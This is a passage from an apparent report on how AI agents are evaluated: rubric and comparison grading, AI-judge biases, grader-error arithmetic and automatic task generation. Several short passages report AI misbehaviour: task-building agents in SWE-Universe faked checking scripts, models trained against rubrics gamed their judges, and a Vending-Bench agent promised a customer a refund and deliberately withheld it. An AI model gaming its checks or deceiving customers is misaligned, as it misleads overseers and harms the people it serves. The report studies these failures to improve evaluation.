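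*XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. An AI model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then turn the draft into true-or-false checks, mostly 15 to 40 per task, each weighted from 1 to 10. The team dropped tasks whose grading depended on subjective preference, so the benchmark excludes some of the most open-ended work.

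PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was an early benchmark with very large rubrics. Agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and OpenAI wrote the rubrics with the papers' authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the reproduction of a paper into its main results, then into experiments, and so on down to items that a grader can pass or fail. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the items directly below it. The 20 trees have 8,316 pass-or-fail items, about 416 per paper.

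OpenAI also tested PaperBench's AI judge against human experts. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of genuine passes it found. The judge cost about $66 to grade one attempt, while an expert needed tens of hours. But PaperBench has an advantage over the memo task because the published paper shows what a successful result looks like.

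Some evaluators use stricter rules to keep small merits from outweighing a serious fault. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, grades the legal tasks in Harvey LAB this way, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A document gets credit only if it meets every criterion, and it scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, such as a quotation that appears in none of the source files.

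The median rubric in this set has 55 criteria, so small failure rates compound. An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time, independently, would meet all 55 on only a third of the tasks. Judging errors compound in the same way. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of met criteria would give a flawless document full marks only 58% of the time. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of three judges, which makes the score less noisy but would not raise it if all three were this strict.

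### Head-to-head comparisons

A grader who compares two memos directly can give credit for a good point that no rubric lists, and doesn't have to decide in advance how much each point is worth. The usual way to turn many such comparisons into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two agents' ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A program chooses the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, its odds of winning are three to one and its rating is 191 points higher. If B beats C equally often, the odds multiply to nine to one, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time.

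The model assumes that all the work lies on a single scale from worse to better. That assumption would fail if graders preferred A to B for its analysis, B to C for its layout and C to A for its brevity. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), an expert made 135 comparisons of web pages that agents had built from design files, and only 4.2% of the preferences formed such a cycle.

A bigger limitation is that ratings are relative, so an agent can lead a ranking without producing usable work. When the same expert rated the quality of the winning pages, about 40% fell below the expert's standard for acceptable work.

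### GDPval and its AI-graded version

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark built on comparisons. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It selects occupations with mostly digital work and high total wages, such as law and financial analysis. The professionals who wrote the 1,320 tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. Each task pairs a request with the professional's own finished work. The median task in the public subset of 220 takes about five hours.

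Other experts in the same occupation grade a model by comparing its work with the professional's, both unlabeled, and choosing the better one or calling a tie. OpenAI ran each model three times on each public task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took just over an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, or about $300,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

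The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, so GDPval is a weak test of whether a model can work out what a client left unsaid.

GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis, replaces the experts with AI judges. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks in the same harness, with up to 250 turns per task. The evaluation software picks two models' submissions for the same task, labels them A and B at random, and gives them to a judge along with the request and reference files. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, and it picks a winner or declares a tie. Models are first compared with many opponents, then mostly with those that have similar ratings, because a lopsided comparison adds little information.

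In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these leaders:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1840–1892 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 1832–1882 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829–1883 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 1815–1861 |

A nine-point lead means that the top model should win 51% of comparisons with the second, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the order at the top. The top model's rating of 1866 implies an 82% win rate against the reference model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had tied the scale to human work instead. Because the reference point is now a model, the 1866 rating doesn't show whether the work is as good as a professional's.

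*XpertBench* gives its AI judge a rubric and one worked example for each task. Experts first grade GPT-5's answer and explain their grades. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given that graded answer before it marks another model's work. Its rate of agreement with experts minus its rate of disagreement was 52%, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. The examples take experts so much work that the team could use this method on only 245 tasks.

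Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on those tasks, with 66.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the test and scored 38.2%, the lowest of the 14 models listed. With a good rubric, a judge can check things like whether a report names a particular regulation without being able to do the task itself. But a model that often gets the analysis wrong is a weak judge of whether someone else's is right.

### Measuring agreement with κ

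Raw agreement can make graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of memos. Even if they marked at random, both would pass a memo 64% of the time and both would fail it 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of memos. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts this expected agreement:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two graders agree on 84% of memos, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a five-point scale, researchers often use a weighted version in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

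Gupta and Chandwani used weighted κ to test whether expert guidance makes AI judges more consistent. Three judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI graded the same 92 runs of the web-page tasks twice. The average κ between judges was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced front-end engineers. The engineers tied their criteria to visible events, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it built the page's components. Judges can agree on such events more easily than on whether the agent planned well.

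The comparison changed the number and content of the rubrics as well as their authors, so expertise may not explain all of the improvement. It also measures only whether the AI judges agree with one another. On individual runs, the human expert and the AI judges agreed at close to chance level, with a κ of 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for the working process. The low agreement on the page is the more serious problem, because the expert and the AI judges were evaluating the same thing. The low agreement on process is less surprising, since the expert was judging finished pages.

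The expert and the judges agreed more closely on overall rankings, with both placing Google's Gemini CLI harness below Claude Code and Codex. The judges also ranked one of those two above the other, while the expert's preferences showed no significant difference between them. Random errors partly cancel over many runs, so a judge can be unreliable on single pieces of work and still identify a clearly weaker system.

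### How grader errors change a score

Errors do not cancel when a judge accepts bad work more often than it rejects good work. Let *p* be the true success rate, TPR the share of good work that the judge accepts and FPR the share of bad work that it accepts. Good work contributes TPR × *p* to the observed score and bad work contributes FPR × (1 − *p*), so:

**observed = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)**

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, and the judge rejects 5% of good work and accepts 20% of bad work. The observed score is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 42.5%, and about a third of the accepted work is bad. The score is most inflated on hard tasks, where most work is bad, and even an agent that never succeeded would score 20%.

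Errors also make it harder to tell models apart. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share *e* of both good and bad work, the formula becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. The difference between two models therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*:

| Judge's error rate | Model with a true rate of 40% | Model with a true rate of 30% | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
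| 20% | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| 30% | 46% | 42% | 4 points |

At an error rate of 20%, the stronger model still comes out ahead on average, but evaluators would need nearly three times as many tasks to detect the same difference, because the number required grows with 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate.

The better model may no longer score higher if the judge is more lenient with one model than with another. Suppose the judge still accepts 95% of good work from both models. One has a true rate of 30% but writes so well that the judge also accepts 35% of its bad work, so it scores 53%. The other has a true rate of 40% but writes more plainly, and the judge accepts only 20% of its bad work, so it scores 50%. Adding more tasks would not correct this ranking, but it would make evaluators more confident in it.

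Artificial Analysis partly allows for judges' random errors in GDPval-AA by using a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each judge a quality η. In the standard form of this variant, the judge picks A with probability η*P* + (1 − η)(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that A's work is better. Artificial Analysis estimates η from AI judges' earlier GDPval-AA verdicts, so the estimates can help identify a judge that is inconsistent with the others, but not a bias that all of them share.

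### Known faults of AI judges

A longer answer can score higher because it has more chances to mention what a rubric lists. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when scoring HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against physicians' rubrics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does the same for a version of the test aimed at professionals.

Length might also explain an odd result on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it should lose about 56% of their comparisons. Yet Astra did better on GDP.pdf, a rubric-graded test on long documents, where it met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol. OpenAI trained Astra to include only the context that matters, so the GDPval-AA judges may have preferred fuller documents. But Astra also took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for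 Sol, so it may have done less thorough work, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

Gupta and Chandwani also had agents make educational videos and animations, and compared an AI judge's preferences with those of human experts in 275 matched comparisons. The experts gave Codex and Gemini CLI the same win rate, 34.2%, while the judge gave Codex 33.1% and Gemini CLI 47.8%. Gupta and Chandwani think the judge probably gave too much weight to production polish and too little to accurate content.

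**Related models.** Another possible explanation is that the judge in that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured Gemini CLI because it was running the same model. The evidence for favouritism is mixed, though. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the web-page tasks, it gave all three harnesses higher scores than the other judges did, but still ranked Gemini CLI last.

Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GDPval's automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5. The grader agreed less well with experts on work by strong OpenAI models. They consider this consistent with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind among its judges for Harvey LAB, but it still uses models from three companies to limit the effect of any one judge's bias. Using several judges doesn't correct biases they share, such as giving longer documents higher scores.

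**A judge can't catch an invented fact if it never sees the sources.** In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark of office work, the judge that applies the rubric sees only the submitted files. It is instructed to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail them because it can't open the source. This avoids penalizing genuine citations, but an agent could invent a contract clause, cite it in the correct format, and pass.

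Artificial Analysis added a separate hallucination check to Harvey LAB after Harvey's studies showed that hallucinations often decide which of two thorough documents experts prefer. One model lists claims that seem to contradict the source files or have no basis in them. A second model re-examines each flagged claim and dismisses weak objections. The check excludes citations of case law and statutes, so it would not catch a memo that relies on a nonexistent court case.

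### Training against the rubric

Developers can also use rubric scores to train models. The model produces several answers, a judge grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can improve the model's work, but it also rewards anything else that raises the score.

Suppose the model with a true success rate of 30% improves to 35% and also learns to write bad work that the judge accepts half the time. Its observed score rises from 42.5% to 65.8%, a gain of about 23 points, although its true success rate rose by only five.

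Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a large scoring model in place of human preferences and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the scores from the imitation kept rising, but those from the original rose at first and then fell. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model partly on rubric grades. To guard against such tricks, it used rules, listed in its 2025 technical report, against opening with praise for the user and against explaining why the answer is good.

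*LH-Bench* has a small version of the problem, even without any training. Its agents work from the same expert guidance that the judges' rubrics are based on. In seven matched pairs of runs, the guidance raised the average score by 0.33 on a five-point scale. Some of the improvement was real, since only two of the seven runs without guidance produced a page that would deploy. But an agent that follows the prescribed steps earns points for following them, whether or not they improve the page. Seven pairs are too few to separate the two effects.

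Private tasks help because developers can't train on their exact rubrics. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming. It later dropped GDPval-AA, which uses only public tasks, from the index. But if a developer trains its model with the same AI judge that an evaluator uses, the model can learn that judge's weaknesses without seeing the test.

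### What agreement with humans can show

Defenders of AI judges can reply that human experts are inconsistent too. METR's four maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. GDPval compares human and AI graders more directly. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the automatic grader and experts, counting the same choice as full agreement, a tie called by only one grader as half, and opposite winners as none.

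The five-point difference is more significant than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from that baseline, the automatic grader achieves about three-quarters of the agreement that experts achieve with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

Even if the automatic grader agreed with experts as often as experts agree with each other, that would not show that either is right. Suppose there are no ties, one submission is always truly better, and graders make independent mistakes. If each expert is right with probability *q*, two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 70.8% gives a *q* of about 82%, and the same reasoning gives the automatic grader an accuracy of about 74%. Both would be respectable, but they depend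 on the mistakes being independent.

Graders who share a bias can agree much more often than they are right. If an expert and an AI judge both chose whichever memo looked more professional, they would always agree, even if appearance had nothing to do with the quality of the analysis. GDPval's experts seem to respond to presentation. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mainly for layout faults, raised its win rate among them by five percentage points. Part of this preference is justified because clients care about layout too, but we can't tell how much from agreement rates.

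Evaluators can test for some biases that judges share by planting faults. For example, they could take a strong memo, remove the paragraph about the customer's contract, tidy the layout and see whether judges still prefer the original. They know which memo is better without asking anyone. But the test covers only the faults they thought to plant.

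## Can tasks be generated automatically?

Planting a fault is also a cheap way to make a whole task. If a program breaks working software, evaluators already have the correct version and a set of tests that distinguish the two, so no expert has to write an answer key. Most methods of generating tasks use a similar shortcut. They can produce tasks for a few cents to about $20 each, but mainly where a program can already check the result. The filters that remove faulty tasks can also remove hard ones.

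### Mining past repairs

A programmer who fixes a reported bug in a public software project submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automatically turned past pull requests into tasks.

One program collects pull requests that fix a reported bug and include tests, and separates the repair from the tests. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing the software. The program then runs the tests before and after applying the repair. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the repair and every test that failed passes afterward. In the finished task, the bug report is the instruction, the old code is the environment and the tests are the grader. About 450,000 pull requests yielded 21,336 tasks.

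A larger version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages. Its figures show where candidates drop out:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to a reported issue | 805,598 |
| Come from suitable projects | 583,809 |
| Software installs and the tests detect the repair | 41,349 |
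| Three AI judges find the description clear | 33,049 |
| Three repeat runs give the same results | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The model that worked out how to install the projects cost about $1,900 to run, or six cents per finished task. Building the environments also took 26,400 hours of computing jobs.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, produced 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests. An agent builds each environment and writes a script that must fail on the old code and succeed on the repaired code. Some agents cheated by writing scripts that search the code for the text of the repair without running anything. Such a script meets both conditions, but it would reject a correct repair that was worded differently. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85.0% of attempts produced a script that met both conditions,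 but only 77.8% did so without cheating, so about one in 12 of the scripts that met the conditions was fake. The team added a detector that rejects these scripts while the agent is still working, so the agent can try again.

Tasks mined from existing projects inherit the projects' faults, such as tests that require a name the task description never mentions. *SWE-rebench V2* labels suspect tasks automatically. In a sample, Claude Opus 4.5, given three attempts per task, solved 28% of the tasks labelled clean and 8% of those labelled faulty. Automatic labels can be less reliable than their accuracy suggests. For the original *SWE-rebench*, a model trained on human annotations judged the clarity of descriptions with 79% accuracy, but about 80% of the descriptions in that test belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would have been about as accurate.

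Mining is useful for evaluation mainly because it keeps supplying new tasks, so evaluators can choose repairs made after a model's training ended. But developers can also mine the same projects for training tasks. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking on tasks from *SWE-Universe*, and the model then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Breaking working software

Mining past bug fixes can supply tasks only as fast as programmers fix bugs. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit by installing a working project once and breaking it many times. They ask a model to add a bug to a function, or to rewrite the function from its description in case it introduces a bug by accident. They also alter code by fixed rules, undo past bug fixes and combine several bugs. They keep a change if it makes at least one passing test fail, and a model can then write the bug report.

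The team kept about half of the candidates. They made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to less than nine cents a task, although the $1,360 covered only 10,000 bug reports. Yang and colleagues made the tasks mainly to train models, but they consider them realistic and challenging enough for evaluation too. They also trained a model on human ratings of difficulty. It gave the right rating about 75% of the time, and it rated the tasks about as difficult as those in SWE-bench.

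A model that has to invent bugs tends to repeat itself. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reverses 13,407 real repairs and uses them to train a small model to turn correct code into the kind of broken code that programmers write. An enhanced version, SWE-at-Scale+, first describes the bug in words, then has another model make the change without telling it that the result will be a bug. Three engineers compared generated bugs with real ones in the same code and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the enhanced version's bugs in 61.2% of cases. A result above 50% may mean that the generated bugs are more typical than the real ones, in which case the set lacks some of the odd bugs found in real projects.

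### One specification for the whole task

Many faults in expert-written benchmarks arise because people write the instruction, environment, answer key and grader separately, and the four don't match. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) derives all four from a single specification.

One method starts with interviews with people who know a business process, such as buying parts to fill customers' orders. An engineer turns the rules into a mathematical program with decisions to make, constraints to satisfy and a quantity to optimise, usually cost. Software then draws random values for orders, prices, stock and deadlines, and a solver either finds the best possible plan or rejects those values. For each solved case, the software writes the instruction, fills a business database, records the solution and produces the grader.

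The grader accepts any result that obeys the rules and matches the best achievable value. Suppose two customers each order ten units, the warehouse holds five, and two suppliers offer the rest on equal terms. The agent can give the stock to either customer and buy from either supplier. The task therefore has many acceptable answers, and a program can recognise all of them.

Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and review, which produced 29 patterns of work and 300 tasks. That is about 8 minutes of their time per task, which would cost $20 at $150 an hour, excluding the engineers' time. TheAgentCompany took about 17 hours of work per task. Once the patterns existed, the software generated the tasks in 11 minutes and rejected 732 draws.

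Rana and Ivanov put the result through checks that expert-written benchmarks often fail. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and replaying the solver's solution earned full marks on all 300. An agent that beat the supposed optimum while obeying the rules would have revealed a mistake, but none did in 16,159 trials. Agents followed every rule in 25.9% of trials and found the best plan in 17.4%.

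These checks can't detect a wrong specification. If the expert forgot to mention that a supplier is unreliable, the instruction, solution and grader would all omit it and still be consistent with each other. Rana and Ivanov also exclude work that depends on tacit judgement, negotiation or persuasion, and acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests.

### Tool calls first, story second

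Task writers usually start with a story, such as a customer who wants to change a flight, and then work out which tools the agent needs. Keren and colleagues reverse this order in TASTE, the method behind their harder version of τ²-bench. They sample a sequence of tool calls, such as finding a booking, searching for flights and issuing a refund, and then have a model invent a customer who would need them.

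The sampler chooses each tool according to the two before it. In simplified form:

**P(next tool) ∝ S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ**

*S*⁺ is how often the tool follows the previous two in sequences that an AI judge found plausible, *S*⁻ is how often it does so in implausible ones, and λ sets how much the implausible ones count. Suppose an agent finds and cancels a booking. If changing that booking next accounts for 1% of plausible continuations and 20% of implausible ones, its weight is 0.05 with λ at 1. If issuing a refund accounts for 30% and 10%, its weight is 3, so the sampler picks it 60 times as often. Training raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7% with random sampling to 86.7%.

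The software samples 2,000 sequences for each type of business, groups similar ones and takes one from each group. A model writes the customer's instructions and the database records, and a second agent tries the task with partial hints. Another model then makes the task harder, for example by making the simulated customer vague or adding a suitable flight that turns out to be full. The 278 tasks cost $725 in total, or about $2.60 each. This price does not include building a new environment, because the benchmark reuses the tools and company policies that people had already written for τ²-bench.

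### Model proposals and strict filters

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model designs the tasks. Several agents share a simulated house, each knows different facts, and they can exchange only a few messages. To succeed, each agent must work out what the others need to know.

A coding agent writes the goal in a formal language, then writes the story and each agent's private information to match. A program checks that the objects exist and that the goal requires the requested depth of reasoning about others' knowledge. Two AI judges then score the task on eight criteria, and both must approve it. Finally, agents attempt the task with all the private information revealed. If they still fail, the software rejects the task because it is too hard for reasons unrelated to sharing knowledge.

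An attempt at generating a task costs about $0.52, and a task that passes generation costs about $0.74. After filtering, each task in the final benchmark costs about $9.70, 13 times as much as one that only passes generation. The strict filtering is necessary because, without the full-information run, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even for agents that had all the information.

| Method | Finished tasks | Approximate cost per task | Evidence that a task can be solved |
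|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | $0.09 | The original code passes the tests |
| TASTE | 278 | $2.60 | An agent solved it with hints |
| EnactToM | 300 | $9.70 | Agents solved it with full information |
| Anchor | 300 | $20 plus engineering | A solver found the best plan |

The first and last figures include people's time at $150 an hour, while the middle two cover only the cost of running models. None includes the cost of the research to develop the method.

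### How filters remove hard tasks

Generators produce many impossible tasks. Keeping only the tasks that a reference agent can solve filters these out, but it also discards many sound tasks that are hard. Suppose a generator produces 800 sound tasks, 200 of them hard, and the reference agent solves 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The filter would keep 570 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, reducing the share of hard tasks from 25% to about 10%.

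| | Sound candidates | Solved by the reference agent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 570 |
| Hard | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Hard tasks as a share of the total | 25% | | 9.5% |

The filter has removed 70% of the hard tasks, so the benchmark saturates sooner and separates strong models less well. If two models both solve 95% of easy tasks, but one solves 30% of hard tasks and the other 60%, their scores would differ by 7.5 points on all 800 tasks and by 2.9 points on the 630 that remain. The second figure assumes that the surviving hard tasks are as difficult as those the filter removed. They are probably easier, since the reference agent could solve them, so the gap would probably be even smaller.

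Keeping only the tasks the agent fails causes the opposite problem. If the generator also produced 200 impossible tasks, the agent would fail 30 easy tasks, 140 hard ones and all 200 impossible ones, so more than half of the tasks in the benchmark would be impossible.

The best approach is to prove that a task is solvable without relying on an agent to solve it. Mined tasks come with a human repair, *SWE-smith* has the original code, and Anchor has its solver. But even a solver can reject sound tasks. Anchor rejected 457 draws because its solver ran out of time, and some may have had solutions.

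TASTE and EnactToM have no such proof, so they help the reference agent instead. Keren and colleagues tested their hint-assisted agent on τ²-bench tasks that human reviewers had already examined. It accepted 75% of the sound airline tasks and 83% of the sound retail tasks, and almost everything it accepted was sound. The hints also let the agent accept some very hard tasks. The finished tasks include 15 that no agent solved without hints, and the researchers found nothing wrong with any of them when they checked by hand.

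### Near-duplicates

A generator can produce thousands of tasks that provide little more evidence than a few hundred. Under the correction for related tasks given earlier, the effective number of tasks approaches a limit as families grow:

**effective tasks → number of families / ρ**

*SWE-smith*'s 50,137 tasks come from 128 projects. If ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same project, is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 255 independent tasks. Generating a million more from the same projects would raise that to no more than 256. If ρ is also 0.5 within each of Anchor's 29 patterns, its 300 tasks are equivalent to about 53. The true correlations may be much lower, but generating more tasks from the same sources can never raise the equivalent number above the number of sources divided by ρ.

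Combining tasks can make the overlap worse. In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) record which functions each test runs, blank out those functions and ask an agent to rewrite them from a description. Of their 600 tasks, 484 combine several of these exercises, and the same tests can appear in more than one task. Combining exercises is a good way to make tasks longer and harder, and the best system solved only 37.8%. But an agent that can't rebuild one function may fail every task that includes it.

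*SWE-at-Scale* reports that after 200 attempts to break the same file, 88% of the usable bugs were still unique. But bugs with different text can require the same skill to fix, so counting unique bugs doesn't show how many different skills the tasks test.

### Shared blind spots and simulated users

TASTE uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether a sequence is plausible, write the basic task and check that it can be solved. If the model misunderstands an airline's policy in the same way at each step, the faulty task will pass. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Juneja and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rarely flagged tasks whose private information gave away the strategy, while Kimi K2.5 tended to accept rules that had no effect on the task. Requiring both models to approve a task catches both kinds of fault, but not those that both models miss.

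A model may also have an advantage on tasks it created. When *SWE-at-Scale* tested one of *SWE-smith*'s methods for comparison, GPT-5.4 mini fixed 56% of the bugs it had planted, but 36% and 40% of those planted by two other models. The pattern did not recur with another method, so the evidence is mixed. *SWE-at-Scale* reduced the risk by never giving a model a task whose description it had written, but this rule doesn't prevent a model from being given a bug it planted.

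Simulated users are another source of error, because the model playing the user can change which agent scores higher. On TASTE's airline tasks, the agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 49% and the one based on Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, the GPT-5.2 agent scored 34% and the Gemini agent scored 56%. Each agent did worse with a customer based on its own model, so a simple bias toward agents built on the same model can't explain the reversal.

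It is unclear which simulated customer is closer to a real one. TASTE makes its customers difficult by giving them behaviours from a list the researchers compiled, such as giving wrong information or demanding something the policy forbids. Real customers do these things too, but the list doesn't show how often. To find out, evaluators would have to compare simulated conversations with real ones.

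### Do generated tasks rank models correctly?

*SWE-at-Scale* tested four models on human-written and generated tasks. The tasks in the last row of this table come from a *SWE-smith* method in which a fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, planted the bugs.

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (human) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 69.6% |
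| DeepSWE (human) | 58.7% | 63.4% | 54.4% | 24.3% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 37.0% | 35.3% | 33.2% | 16.8% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 44.4% | 42.2% | 48.5% | 31.7% |
| SWE-smith method | 64.9% | 51.6% | 77.8% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.4 mini ranks last on every set. The order of the other three models varies, even between the two human-written sets. SWE-at-Scale+ ranks the models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified, but on tasks generated with the *SWE-smith* method, DeepSeek scores 13 points higher than a model that beat it on both human-written sets. So generated tasks can identify a clearly weaker model, but the order of closely matched models depends on how the generator works.

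The results from TASTE are also mixed. A rank correlation compares the agents' rankings on the old and new tasks, and is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, the correlation is 0.82 for airline tasks, 0.90 for retail and 0.97 for telecoms. With Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, it is 0.29, 0.37 and 0.89. These figures come from only five or six agents, so one unusual result can change them a lot.

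The ranking may change because the new tasks test something important that the old ones missed, so a change isn't necessarily a fault. Deciding between the rankings requires a third measure, such as how well the agents do with real customers.

Making tasks harder can also make the ranking of models unreliable. Juneja and colleagues produced a hard set by showing the generator mostly examples that leading models had failed. Gemini Pro's average success rate fell from 39.2% on the standard set to 6.7% on the hard one. All seven models scored between 3.3% and 8.3% on the hard set, and DeepSeek V3.2 moved from last place to first. The standard errors were about two points, so the scores are too close together to rank the models reliably.

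### Beyond tasks that a program can check

Each of these methods takes its standard of correctness from something that already exists, such as a project's tests, a company's rules or the state of a database. A generator could do the same for part of the investment memo by inventing a company, planting a clause that lets the largest customer leave and checking whether the memo mentions it. But the planted clause doesn't determine whether buying the company is the right decision, and the folder would contain only the problems that someone had thought to include.

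There is little evidence of success with more open-ended work. The language model that proposed tasks for *OSWORLD 2.0* often produced unrealistic files and loopholes, and METR's staff reportedly found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. *EnactToM* partly succeeds because it turns a vague social ability into a physical result. In one failed run, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on but didn't tell its partners until they had put it on another one. A program can detect the misplaced frame without judging the conversation. The method wouldn't work for a conversation meant to comfort or persuade someone.

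Simulated businesses can score an agent on a long series of choices without specifying any of them. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices, and simulated customers buy according to a model of demand. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but the model's worst run ended below the starting $500.

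A single simulated business can stay difficult for a long time because it has no fixed answer key to leak and no perfect score to reach, and its designers can add rival shops or dishonest suppliers when agents improve. But profit is only as good a measure as the simulated market allows, since an agent might raise its profit by exploiting a quirk in the demand model. Scoring by profit can also reward bad conduct. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay it.

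The sample also includes only one shop, and the number of different businesses matters more than the number of runs. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary in that shop, but even a thousand wouldn't show whether the agent could run a bakery.

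## Can real use be turned into an evaluation?

When a baker uses an agent for real work, each session leaves a record of what the baker asked for, what the agent did and often what happened afterwards. These records can be used to evaluate the agent without a simulated shop, so nobody has to invent tasks or guess whether they resemble real work. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their own staff use AI, in which the agents looked much weaker than benchmark results suggest. The figures are hard to interpret, mainly because the users chose which tasks to delegate.

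### From a session to a score

Evaluators start by drawing sessions at random, because sessions that users volunteer would include too many triumphs and disasters. They remove private data and sort the sessions by kind of task. For each session, they estimate how long a skilled person would have needed and decide whether the agent succeeded. Models do most of this reading, since few firms could pay people to study thousands of long transcripts. The overall score weights each kind of task by how often it arises:

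**S = Σwₖsₖ**

Here *w*ₖ is the share of sessions that belong to kind *k*, and *s*ₖ is the agent's success rate on that kind.

Deciding whether the agent succeeded is the hardest step. Sometimes the session record shows this, for example when a program crashed at the start and runs at the end. Otherwise, evaluators can try to infer it from what the user did next. A partner who forwards an investment memo unchanged has probably accepted it, while a second request for the same memo probably means the first was rejected. But people also accept bad work, and a user who stops responding may be satisfied or may have given up.

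Some faults are discovered only later. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anyone scoring those sessions on the day of release might have counted them all as successes.

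### What OpenAI measured

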